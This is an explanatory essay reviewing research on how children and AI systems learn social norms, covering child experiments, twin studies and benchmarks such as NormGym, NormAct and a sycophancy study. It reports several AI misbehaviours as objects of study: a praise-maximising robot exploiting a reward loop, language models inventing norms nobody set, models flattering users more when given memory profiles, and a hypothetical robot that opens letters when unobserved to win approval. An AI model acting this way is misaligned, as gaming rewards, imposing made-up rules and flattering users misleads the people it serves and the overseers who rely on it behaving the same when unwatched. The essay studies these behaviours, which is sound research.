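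The case for a better rule is stronger for praise. A robot that maximises praise will exploit a loop of actions that earns it more efficiently the longer it trains, whereas one that treats praise as a comment on its behaviour can learn from the same responses without getting stuck in the loop. It still needs some starting assumptions about what teachers are likely to want, because behaviour alone can't settle that. Given those assumptions, further sessions help it learn how a particular teacher uses praise.

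Dallas and colleagues conclude, from only a few studies, that improvements in the systems that learned most continuously depended more on when human input arrived than on how much there was. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The agent got more feedback but performed worse.

The iCub recordings would allow a more direct test. The researchers have both the teachers' speech and the robot's states, so they could run the same lessons through several learning rules and compare the resulting vocabularies. This would be only a first step, because a robot with a different rule would have said different things, and its teachers would have responded differently.

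## How much of norm learning comes from what the learner already assumes or knows

Three-year-olds can learn a rule from far less teaching than any of the robots received. In some experiments, they watch an adult do something once, hear nothing about rules, and then object when a puppet does it differently. A single demonstration doesn't contain a rule, so the children must supply part of it themselves. They draw on a prior, meaning whatever a learner assumes or knows before the teaching starts. A prior may be innate, designed in, or learned from other data. Language models learn a very large prior from an enormous amount of writing about how people behave, before anyone corrects them.

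### Rules from a single act

A child who obeys a norm may only want to avoid trouble, so obedience is weak evidence that she understands it. Psychologists therefore often have a puppet break the rule, then watch whether the child objects. *The emergence of human prosociality* explains that the puppet's action doesn't affect the child, so her protest suggests that she cares about how the group does things.

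In early versions of these experiments, adults introduced a new action with phrases like "this is the way it goes" and made it obvious they were teaching. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, left out both cues, and children still treated the actions as having a right and a wrong way to do them. Marco Schmidt and three other psychologists reported a more extreme result in 2016. Three-year-olds inferred norms where adults saw none and insisted that others follow them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*. Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, describe children of this age as inferring rules "promiscuously" from very little, such as someone acting on purpose.

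Children can enforce a norm that no adult taught them. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to invent a way of playing with a toy, and then had a new puppet play with it the "wrong" way. The five-year-olds protested about equally often whether they had invented the game with others or alone. The three-year-olds protested too, though less often. Whether the experimenter had asked for a game with rules or just for a way to play made no clear difference.

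*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation, in which a child could protest without any idea of a norm. She may just dislike seeing an object move differently from the way she has seen it move before, and she may have learned that "No!" and "Stop!" are "pushy words" that change what other people do. Similarly, the iCub sometimes said "no" at a suitable moment without representing a rule. Researchers could test this explanation by making the puppet's right and wrong actions equally familiar to the child. It also fits the games that children invented themselves, since a child knows her own way of playing best.

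This explanation fits judgements about harm less well. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) report in *Moral Development* that when young children insist hitting is wrong even with an adult's permission, they give the harm as their reason. A child with nothing but pushy words couldn't give that reason. The protests over arbitrary actions therefore show how readily children object to something different, but they are weaker evidence that children think of it as breaking a group's rule.

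### From "don't" to "not allowed"

Adults make a similar inference when they hear an unexplained "don't". *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) gives the example "Don't dax!", said to a listener who doesn't know what daxing is. The instruction could be advice, like "Don't approach rattlesnakes", or a rule, like "Don't hit your brother".

To find out how people resolve the ambiguity, the researchers had people pass messages down a chain. The first generation of American adults read about an island with two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, where purple berries were poisonous to Glerks. They wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, then rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each person in the next generation read one of those messages instead of the original text,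 wrote a new message and rated the same statements. The chain ran for four generations of about 90 people each, and the researchers repeated it with four other dangers, such as caves with tigers in them.

The original text mentioned no rule or punishment. As the messages passed down the chain, more of them became bare instructions such as "Don't eat the purple berries", with no mention of poison. Average agreement that the act was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had read only the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

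These shifts are less than one point on a six-point scale, and the first readers were already at the midpoint of 3.5 on whether the act was forbidden. The adults apparently half expected a ban once they heard of a danger. The effect is clearer in two variations. In one, Glerks merely found the berries "icky". Agreement that eating them was forbidden rose by about 0.64 points per generation, and it was 1.25 points higher among people who had received a bare instruction than among those who had also received a reason. Later generations also came to believe that the berries were dangerous.

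In the other variation, the original text described the berries as unsafe only for the Glerks' neighbours, the Hibbles, but participants still played Glerk parents. In the first generation, 9% of the messages were bare instructions telling Glerks not to eat the berries. By the fourth generation 44% were, so the Glerks had acquired a rule against food that the original text did not describe as unsafe for them.

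The participants were adults, so the study can't show whether children do the same. Each learner also received only one written message from the teacher. In a family, a child can ask why, and a parent who notices that the child has misunderstood can explain. Giving a reason seems to prevent much of the confusion, but the mothers in Dahl's recordings more often than not gave none.

### What one remark is worth

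Suppose the owner of the household robot says, "Don't put anything on the blue chair." She may be warning it about a loose leg or stating a rule that everyone who visits the flat is expected to respect. Nichols's size principle addresses how far a rule extends, but the robot first has to decide whether there is a rule at all.

Assume that she leaves out the reason 90% of the time when she states a rule, because she thinks everyone knows it, but only 30% of the time when she gives advice. If p is the robot's prior probability that a new "don't" from her is a rule, then after one "don't" without a reason

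P(rule | no reason given) = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)]

| Prior probability of a rule | After one remark | Remarks needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4 |
| 30% | 56% | 3 |
| 80% | 92% | 1 |

All three robots hear the same words, and each remark favours a rule by 3 to 1. The third robot needs only one remark because it was nearly convinced already. The last column understates how many remarks the cautious robots need, because it treats each remark as independent evidence. An owner who left out the reason once will probably leave it out again, so a repeated remark favours a rule by less than 3 to 1.

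The robot with the 80% prior learns rules faster, but it also learns false ones. Suppose the teacher makes 100 such remarks about different things, of which 30 state rules and 70 give advice. She will leave out the reason for 27 of the rules and 21 of the pieces of advice. After one hearing, the robot will take all 48 of these remarks for rules, so it will learn 27 real rules and mistake 21 pieces of advice for rules.

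Obeying those 21 may do little harm. If needlessly avoiding a chair does 1 unit of harm and breaking a real rule does 10, the robot should obey whenever the probability of a rule is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even the most cautious robot in the table puts the probability above that after one remark. The robot can cause problems, though, if it scolds the lodger for putting his coat on the chair, or tells a new robot "Don't use the blue chair" without mentioning the loose leg. A learner can therefore reasonably be quick to obey a possible rule and slow to enforce it or pass it on, whereas the three-year-olds who correct puppets are quick to enforce rules as well as obey them.

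### Whether infants prefer helpers

The experiments with three-year-olds can't show where a prior comes from, because children that age have already had years of teaching. Researchers who suspect that part of the prior is innate have therefore studied infants. In a 2007 experiment, Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling up a hill, another that helped it and a third that hindered it. The infants then tended to reach for the helper.

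Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, as expected by chance. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, then tested hundreds of infants across dozens of laboratories and also found no preference for the helper in the hill scenario. They concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, appears at a later age, or doesn't exist.

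The newest evidence points the other way, though it comes from a different story and measure. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 infants a video of a bear that dropped its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. When the rabbits later appeared on screen together, 22 of the infants looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6. Woo and colleagues add that meta-analyses still find an overall preference for helpful characters.

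The preference was fragile even in this set-up. In a second experiment, with 48 infants, one of the rabbits acted out of character once, after behaving the same way four times. Only 27 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and one of the planned analyses found a preference while others did not. When the odd act came first, the infants showed no preference. A real caregiver is also inconsistent, handing over the ball but taking away the scissors, so an infant who can sort only perfectly consistent characters would get little guidance from this ability at home.

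Liking a helper is also very different from knowing a norm. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) tested knowledge of norms more directly by measuring infants' pupils, which widen when something surprises them. Eleven-month-olds seemed surprised when a group disapproved of somebody who behaved like everyone else, or approved of somebody who behaved differently. If that result holds up, infants link conformity with approval before they can talk. But they could have learned this from other people in their first eleven months, so neither line of research settles whether the expectation is innate.

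### A newcomer that has read everything

A language model's prior is easier to study, because researchers can invent norms that its training text could not have contained. In *NormGym*, the model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shown as a grid from above, with six to ten characters. The newcomer has an errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The community has one hidden norm from a set of 50, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the norm can carry on, but a red X appears on them for one turn.

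The newcomer spends 200 turns in the café and writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then takes that note into new episodes, some in the same café and some in places with a different layout, such as a bank or a library. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The table shows how often the newcomer finished its errand without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Same café | New layout |
|---|---|---|
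| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models (Ministral-3-8B) | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best program trained from scratch | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The other small models were GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, completed 95.7% of its goals, so the errands were not the obstacle for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm.

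The human figure counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, and the researchers used only 25 of the norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had a 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. The figure shows that people can solve most of these puzzles, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not that people are better at them.

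The programs trained from scratch are the closest to a learner without a prior. They used a standard form of reinforcement learning and practised each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as long as the language models had. The better of the two scored 12.7% in the café where it had trained and 2.0% elsewhere. With penalties for violations and collisions, these programs mostly failed to finish their errands, and a stronger algorithm might have done better. Still, the gap between them and the language models is consistent with the results for models trained on caregivers' talk, which learned much more when their word meanings came from adult text.

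### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The newcomer in *NormGym* could learn from its own red Xs, from other characters' red Xs, and from what the others did without getting one. The models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol became convinced that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Other characters made 173 such moves without penalty over the next 56 turns, but the model kept its belief until it received a red X itself.

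The way the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this. The written prompt pointed out the newcomer's own sanctions, whereas other characters' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. The model could also look back over only the last ten turns and up to five earlier ones with sanctions. But the 173 moves in 56 turns average about three per turn, so the last ten turns would have included roughly 30 of them. The short memory therefore can't fully explain why the model ignored these moves.

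People who took the test mostly said that they had relied on watching others, or on watching others and their own violations equally.

The models also invented rules, as the three-year-olds did. The researchers split Claude Opus 5's final notes into separate rules and found that 43% were norms nobody had set, and another 29% only repeated the instructions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but made up a required route to the exit and areas to keep out of. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and about a third of them were at least partly right. Claude Opus 5 would resemble the robot with the 80% prior in the earlier calculation, because it finds more of the real norms than the other models but also adds many false ones.

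The researchers tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Before training, it never finished an errand without a violation. The best method trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other characters' actions. After that training, it finished without a violation in 13.7% of tests, or about 7 of 51, but it still responded almost not at all to how others behaved. A larger model might gain more from the same training, which lasted only 200 updates.

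### Knowing a norm and not using it

A language model's training text is full of everyday norms, so these ought to be much easier for it than zigzag queues. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply such norms without a reminder. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro were given 550 simulated scenes from a robot's point of view, each with an ordinary goal that the robot could reach politely or rudely. The instructions mentioned only the goal.

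The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A hint about the general kind of norm, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Compliance rose most for staying out of private rooms, which the three models together did in 0.7% of trials without a hint and in 71.3% once the researchers stated the rule.

When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they instead described the relevant objects and people in the scene, without mentioning any rule, it rose to 67.1%. The model's existing knowledge of norms was evidently sufficient, but it failed to identify which details of the scene made a norm relevant. An owner might therefore improve her robot's behavior more by telling it "That's the lodger's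 bedroom" than by teaching it more general norms.

A strong prior could also cause errors if it led a model to follow the usual norm in a home that does things differently. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, checked for this in a simulated household celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. They reversed the family's rules in 11 episodes so that, for example, the robot had to serve children before elders. They tested seven models: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, three from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much older GPT-4o), Grok 4.7, and Gemini 4 Argon. The models had passed 57 of the 77 original tests in total, and they passed 56 of those 57 again with the rules reversed.

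The models could do this because their instructions included the household rules, so the test shows that a stated local rule overrides a familiar one, but not that a model would work out the reversal by watching the family eat. Several of these models are newer than those in *NormGym*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.5% across the whole benchmark against 76.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *NormGym* scores therefore probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can infer. Kim and colleagues also found that models were much better at using what somebody had told them earlier (87.4%) than at working out what another person knew or believed (66.1%). A learner needs the second ability too, because a correction from an owner who saw the whole incident has a different meaning from a correction by one who saw only the broken cup.

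### What the tests mean for the three views

If one act or one remark can be enough to teach a child a norm, caregivers don't have to say much. This supports the premise that ordinary interaction carries enough information, but it also makes the length of the interaction less important. The language models fit this pattern. In *NormGym* the stronger ones improved mainly in the first 50 turns and then levelled off, although they went on breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Those who expect long interaction to teach norms can fairly reply that a model with a ten-turn memory and a short note to itself isn't having a long interaction in any useful sense. A better test would use a learner that keeps everything it has seen.

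The programs trained from scratch learned almost nothing that transferred, which gives some support to the view that the learner must bring the right dispositions. However, the language models' advantage came from general training on human data, not a built-in faculty for norms, which favours the weaker version of that view over the stronger one. Byrnes's claim about motivation is harder to assess. *NormGym* told its models about the penalty for violations, so it can't show whether they would have cared about the norms without one. *NormAct* offered no such incentive, and its low scores seem at odds with his expectation that language models inherit human habits from text, since most people would hesitate before walking into a stranger's bedroom. Zhao and colleagues' analysis suggests that the models more often overlooked the norm than sacrificed it to the goal. Once the models had the exact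 rule, though, overlooking the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, while failures to reconcile it with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9% and became the more common problem.

The evidence is most mixed for the view that norms belong to groups. A child who sees one adult do something and concludes that everyone must do it that way is assuming what the rest of the community expects. She will usually be right if the adult is typical, but she would have mistaken the eccentric Awá arrow-maker's bright feathers for a norm. The language models had a whole community to learn from and made poor use of it, so giving a machine more teachers won't help much until it learns from what happens to other people. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with one accurate statement of the norm than with 200 turns among people who followed it. A single teacher who states the group's rules accurately may therefore help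 such a machine more than a crowd would.

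## Whether norms learned from a few people last and transfer

People may not follow a rule once the teacher has left the room, even if she stated it clearly. Researchers usually test norm learners soon after the lesson and in the same place. Grazyna Kochanska's group of psychologists in Iowa went further and left young children alone with toys that their mothers had told them not to touch.

### When the mother leaves the room

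Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. At four ages, each mother and child spent time in a laboratory furnished like a living room, with attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach. The mother told the child not to play with them and enforced the ban throughout the visit.

Whenever the child turned towards the shelf, coders recorded how she responded. They coded "committed compliance" if she looked without trying to touch, turned away by herself or said something like "no touch". They coded "situational compliance" if she stopped when her mother intervened but soon returned to the shelf. Mothers also asked the children to tidy up many other toys. Committed children moved from pile to pile unprompted, while situational ones worked half-heartedly or needed reminders.

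| Age | Forbidden toys: committed | Forbidden toys: situational | Tidying up: committed | Tidying up: situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 40% | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| 22 months | 78% | 9% | 21% | 27% |
| 33 months | 90% | 4% | 21% | 31% |
| 45 months | 85% | 4% | 29% | 32% |

The percentages are shares of the 30-second periods that the coders judged. In most of the remaining periods, the child did not comply. Children evidently learn to hold back much earlier than they learn to keep at a dull task, whereas the robot gym coach never learned when to hold back.

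At the end of the visits, the mother repeated the ban, gave the child a boring sorting task and went into the next room for eight minutes. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys for a minute and left. The researchers scored how well each child kept the ban by combining several measures, such as how long she held out and how much she played with the toys.

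Children who had shown more committed compliance kept the ban better when alone. The model predicted that a child one standard deviation higher in committed compliance, but alike in everything else the researchers measured, would score 0.26 standard deviations higher when alone. The figure for situational compliance was −0.24, so children who obeyed only under pressure did worse when alone. How forcefully the mother enforced her rules made no clear difference after the researchers allowed for both kinds of compliance.

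These are moderate effects, and the children's behaviour when alone was not very stable. Scores at different ages had an average correlation of 0.21, so a child's score at one age explained only about 4% of the differences between children at another. The links were also specific to the kind of rule. Children who willingly left the toys alone were no more likely than others to tidy up willingly, except slightly at 14 months.

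The test is also easy in some ways. The mother was just behind the door, and she had been enforcing the same ban on the same shelf for much of the visit. The ban was closer to a command than a norm, since nobody outside the laboratory expects children to leave those toys alone, and the child had just watched an adult play with them. Unlike in the puppet experiments, the coders did not record whether the child protested when somebody else broke the rule.

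It is also uncertain whether "committed" children cared about the rule. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* points out that it is hard to judge why a child complies. In the 2001 study, more fearful children tended to show more committed compliance with the ban (a correlation of 0.38 at 22 months), but not with tidying up. Some of the apparent willingness to leave the toys alone may therefore have been caution.

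### From toddlers to ten-year-olds

The link between willing obedience and later conduct has appeared in other groups of children. Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig (1995), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, observed 99 children at 26 to 41 months and again at 43 to 56 months. Committed, or willing, compliance at the first age predicted how well the children followed rules at the second, but situational compliance did not.

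A third group of 100 families provides evidence over a longer period and from outside the home. Kochanska, Koenig and colleagues (2010), in *Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years, moral self*, observed whether children kept their mothers' and fathers' rules when alone at 25, 38 and 52 months. At 80 months, parents and teachers rated the children on behaviour such as keeping rules and helping others. Children who had better kept both parents' rules were rated higher. For the mother's rules, the link seemed to be mediated by how the children described themselves in a puppet interview at 67 months. A child who sees herself as someone who keeps rules has a reason to keep them even when her mother is absent.

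*(Positive) power to the child* (Kochanska, Kim and Boldt, 2015) reports that by the age of ten, children with a history of willingness towards their parents also felt more obliged to obey them. That is a lasting effect, but feeling obliged to obey a parent is different from being committed to what the parent taught. A child who felt only the obligation could still do something cruel because a parent told her to.

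None of these studies can show that upbringing caused the differences. In *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, Kochanska and Aksan (2006) describe willingness towards parents as a trait-like quality rooted in both temperament and family relationships. A patient, careful mother may have a patient, careful child partly because they share genes. Temperament and upbringing can also interact. In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, Kochanska found that gentle discipline promoted conscience in children who had been fearful toddlers, while for fearless ones a secure and responsive relationship with the mother mattered instead. The same teaching can therefore have different results in different learners, as those who stress the learner's dispositions would expect.

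### Home rules and playground rules

If a norm transfers to new people, a child who has learned it from her mother should also follow it with others. The 2001 study offers a little evidence on this. The researchers rated how willingly each child cooperated at 33 months when the experimenter asked her to stop one activity and start another. This willingness correlated at only 0.23 with committed compliance with the mother, so each explained about 5% of the variation in the other.

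This fits group socialisation theory, which Judith Rich Harris proposed in 1995. According to the theory, children learn how to behave outside the home by identifying with a group of peers and adopting its norms. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, Harris accepts that parents influence their children but argues that this influence is limited to how the children behave at home. For example, a girl who has learned to say grace at her parents' table will keep saying it there but may never think to say it in the school canteen.

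Harris's best-known example is accent. In an interview with Edge, she said that children start to replace the accent they learned at home with that of their peers by nursery-school age, when they still spend more time with their parents. If hours of contact determined accent, children should keep their parents' accent. This directly challenges the idea that one teacher is sufficient given enough time, and it fits the view that norms belong to groups.

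Accent may be a special case, though. *The Ethan Experience* suggests that immigrants' children who grow up with native accents have an innate filter that screens out the foreign features of their parents' speech before they notice them. One son insisted that everyone in his family sounded the same. A child who hears only one accent cannot choose between his parents' and his friends'. Children do notice when their parents and friends have different rules about swearing or sharing, so the accent example does not show whose rules they would follow.

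Accent is also an unusually clear case of home and peers teaching different things. They agree on many other important norms. A child's mother, her teacher and other children all tell her not to hit people, so if she behaves well at school, either home or peers could be responsible. Parents can also influence which peers their child meets by choosing where to live or which school to use, so under Harris's theory they would have an indirect effect on norms outside the home.

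The teachers' ratings at 80 months seem to count against a strict separation of domains, since children who had kept their parents' rules were later rated as better behaved, including at school. But the ratings also included the parents' opinions, and Harris would point to genes as another explanation. She argues that, because of genetic effects and differences between contexts, the evidence she had could not rule out that parenting has no long-term effects. This is a weaker claim than saying it has none. A study that can't separate upbringing from genes can't rule out a large effect of upbringing either.

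### What twins can show about upbringing

Twin studies are the usual way of trying to separate the two. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If twins of both kinds grow up equally alike in their surroundings, then

correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = A/2 + C

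where A is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and C is the share that comes from the environment the twins have in common. Doubling the second line and subtracting the first gives

C = 2 × (fraternal correlation) − (identical correlation)

Suppose researchers measure how readily children share their toys, and find correlations of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. The shared environment then accounts for 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, or 20% of the differences. If the fraternal correlation had fallen to 0.3 by the time the twins were adults, while the identical correlation stayed at 0.6, the estimate would be zero, and growing up together would no longer explain any of the differences.

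Even then, the twins might have learned to share from their parents. The calculation measures differences between people, so it misses anything that every family teaches equally well. If all children learned not to bite from their parents, C would be zero for biting. Twin studies are therefore less useful for studying widely shared norms than for studying questions on which families disagree, such as religion or politics.

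A high estimate of C would not prove that the parents were responsible, because twins also share a street, a school and often friends. C also leaves out effects that differ between siblings. If gentle discipline works on a fearful twin but not on her fearless sister, the standard calculation attributes the difference mostly to genes or to each twin's own experiences. Defenders of parental influence cite such effects, but Harris replies that they can't justify the usual view of development.

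### Whether children judge as their mothers do

A simpler approach is to ask mothers and children the same moral questions. In *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019) gave children aged three to six and their mothers child-friendly versions of five trolley dilemmas. Mothers' and children's answers were correlated in all five, in a sample of 56. Parents rarely explain to children when it is acceptable to divert a trolley, so if the resemblance is real, children may be picking up judgements that nobody deliberately taught them.

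In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) asked a sample of 75 about five dilemmas and found a less clear resemblance. Children's answers were generally similar to mothers', but mothers and children showed no significant agreement on individual dilemmas.

The two results are compatible only if we distinguish mothers and children holding similar views overall from children agreeing with their own mothers. Suppose 80% of mothers and 80% of children approve of diverting the trolley. Even if no mother influenced her child's answer, 68% of pairs would agree (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). To show that children learn from their own mothers, researchers need more agreement than that. The 2019 study found more agreement than expected by chance and the 2026 study did not, but with samples this small, a weak effect could easily appear in one study and be missed in the other. Shared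 genes or a neighbourhood where most people think alike could also produce the extra agreement.

Both studies tested judgements about rare emergencies, and all the children were still at an age when mothers are a large part of their lives. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether children keep their parents' values after leaving home.

### How long a robot keeps a lesson

The simplest way for a machine to lose a norm is to lose its record of it, as the forgetful robot lost the names of objects. But a robot that stores everything eventually has a memory too large to search. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by letting users teach the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 what to remember.

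The robot's software organises its experiences as a tree, with individual observations at the bottom and summaries of tasks and days above them. Each item has an expiry time. For a single observation it might be 15 minutes after the event, and for a record of a completed goal one day. When an item expires, a language model gives it a relevance score α, and the program extends its life:

new expiry time = old expiry time + α × default lifetime

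If the robot saw the owner put a letter in a drawer at 10:00, the observation would expire at 10:15. With a score of 0, the robot would forget the observation. With a score of 8, the robot would keep it for another 8 × 15 = 120 minutes, until 12:15, and then assess it again. The language model can also make the robot keep an item permanently.

The model bases its scores on a list of rules in plain English. If a user asks about something the robot has forgotten, she can tell it that such things matter, and another language model revises the list. Bärmann and colleagues tested this with simulated household tasks and 20.5 hours of recordings from the real robot. After one round of feedback, the system answered 70% more questions correctly than before, and its memory was 45% smaller than it would have been without forgetting. It sometimes generalised sensibly, for example by learning to remember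 valuable items in general.

This is good evidence that a robot can keep a user's priorities and apply them to later events. However, the feedback came from a program that turned each question into an instruction such as "You should always remember X". The robot also ran the system live for several weeks, but Bärmann and colleagues assessed that period only qualitatively. They leave open what should happen when two users' priorities conflict, a case in which the difference between a preference and a norm would start to matter.

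A robot that stored its norms on such a list could forget the evening on which its owner told it about the lodger's letters and still keep the rule, because rules don't expire with the events that prompted them. The language model that revises the list may delete a rule by mistake, but the owner can read the list and put the rule back, which she couldn't do if the lesson were spread across a neural network.

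A robot can also store a rule and fail to use it. Most of the system's mistakes occurred when the information was in memory but the robot failed to find it. A household robot could have a perfect record of the rule about letters and still open one because it didn't look the rule up. In *NormGym*, by contrast, the strongest models applied their written notes almost as well in a new layout as in the original café, though they weren't tested after a long gap.

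### Learning the norm or learning to please

A machine that remembers its teacher well may use that memory to win her approval. In language models, researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether sycophancy increases with a history of real use. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, but in one continuous conversation, making an average of 90 queries each.

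The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, such as whether the user had been wrong not to react more enthusiastically to something. All ten came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a "memory profile" summarising what those conversations revealed about the student.

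| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

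The forum's verdict roughly represents what a community expects, and the user is in the teacher's position. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised some wrongdoing in 70% of its answers, so it evidently knew many of the relevant norms. It mentioned them much less often when given a profile of the person asking.

The memory profiles had a much larger effect than the long conversation histories on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversations had little effect on the first two models. For Gemini, real conversations produced a rise of 12 points, but unrelated conversations of the same length produced a rise of 9. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, engineers could keep the memory and change the instruction.

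The result for GPT 5.1 also shows that familiarity with a user doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. All five models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and none was trained by the students. They only read a record of conversations, most of which had nothing to do with right and wrong. The study therefore shows how a model can favour a familiar user over a community, but not what would happen if that user had spent months teaching it norms.

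Adjusting to the user is not always a fault. In a second test, students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. The match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had correctly worked out those views, but not otherwise. Someone who wants arguments that suit her views may welcome this, as she would welcome a robot that keeps her records in the order she prefers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift that allows for such cases. It labels each user claim by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, and penalizes a model only for agreeing when it should have corrected the user. Another test, SYCON Bench, measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure. The same measure would suit a household robot, whose owner might ask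 three times to see what is in the lodger's letter.

If a machine remembers past events, people can also talk it out of a norm by citing one that never happened. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with long-term memory, includes questions about plausible but false events to check whether the assistant will claim to remember them. A guest could tell the robot, "She said last month that I could open his post." If the robot agreed in order to be pleasant, it would break the rule even though it still remembered it.

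### A test three months later

A follow-up study could test whether a robot has learned a norm, has learned what its owner wants, or acts only to get her approval. For example, researchers could return three months after an owner has taught her robot to leave the lodger's letters unopened and to keep her own records in a certain order.

| Situation | Learned the norm | Learned what the owner wants | Learned to win her approval |
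|---|---|---|---|
| A guest asks it to open a letter, and the owner will hear about it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Opening a letter would help with an errand, and nobody will find out | Leaves it closed | Leaves it closed | Opens it |
| The owner herself asks it to open a letter | Objects | Opens it | Opens it |
| It moves to a new owner who has never mentioned post | Leaves letters closed | Asks what she wants | Opens them if that pleases her |
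| The owner asks it to rearrange her records | Does so | Does so | Does so |

The third situation, which requires the teacher to contradict her own lesson, is the most informative, but studies of teaching hardly ever include it. Researchers usually test whether a lesson has worked by checking whether the learner does what the teacher says. The last row helps distinguish principle from stubbornness, because a robot that refused to rearrange the records would not have understood the difference between a norm and a preference.

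For the actual experiment, the researchers would need a norm that the robot couldn't have read about, unlike the one about letters, but that the residents of a building expect of one another. They could teach it to half the residents some time beforehand and let each of them teach one robot. The second situation would work only if the robot couldn't tell that anyone was recording it.

The study would also have to be much larger than most robot studies so far. If robots kept the norm in 90% of cases straight after teaching and 70% three months later, researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 60 robots in each, every one with a different teacher, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Unlike in studies of children, they could assign teachers at random, which would remove the confusion between genes and upbringing, and copy each learner's memory before the test. They could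 then test the guest's request, the owner's request and the empty room on learners with exactly the same past.
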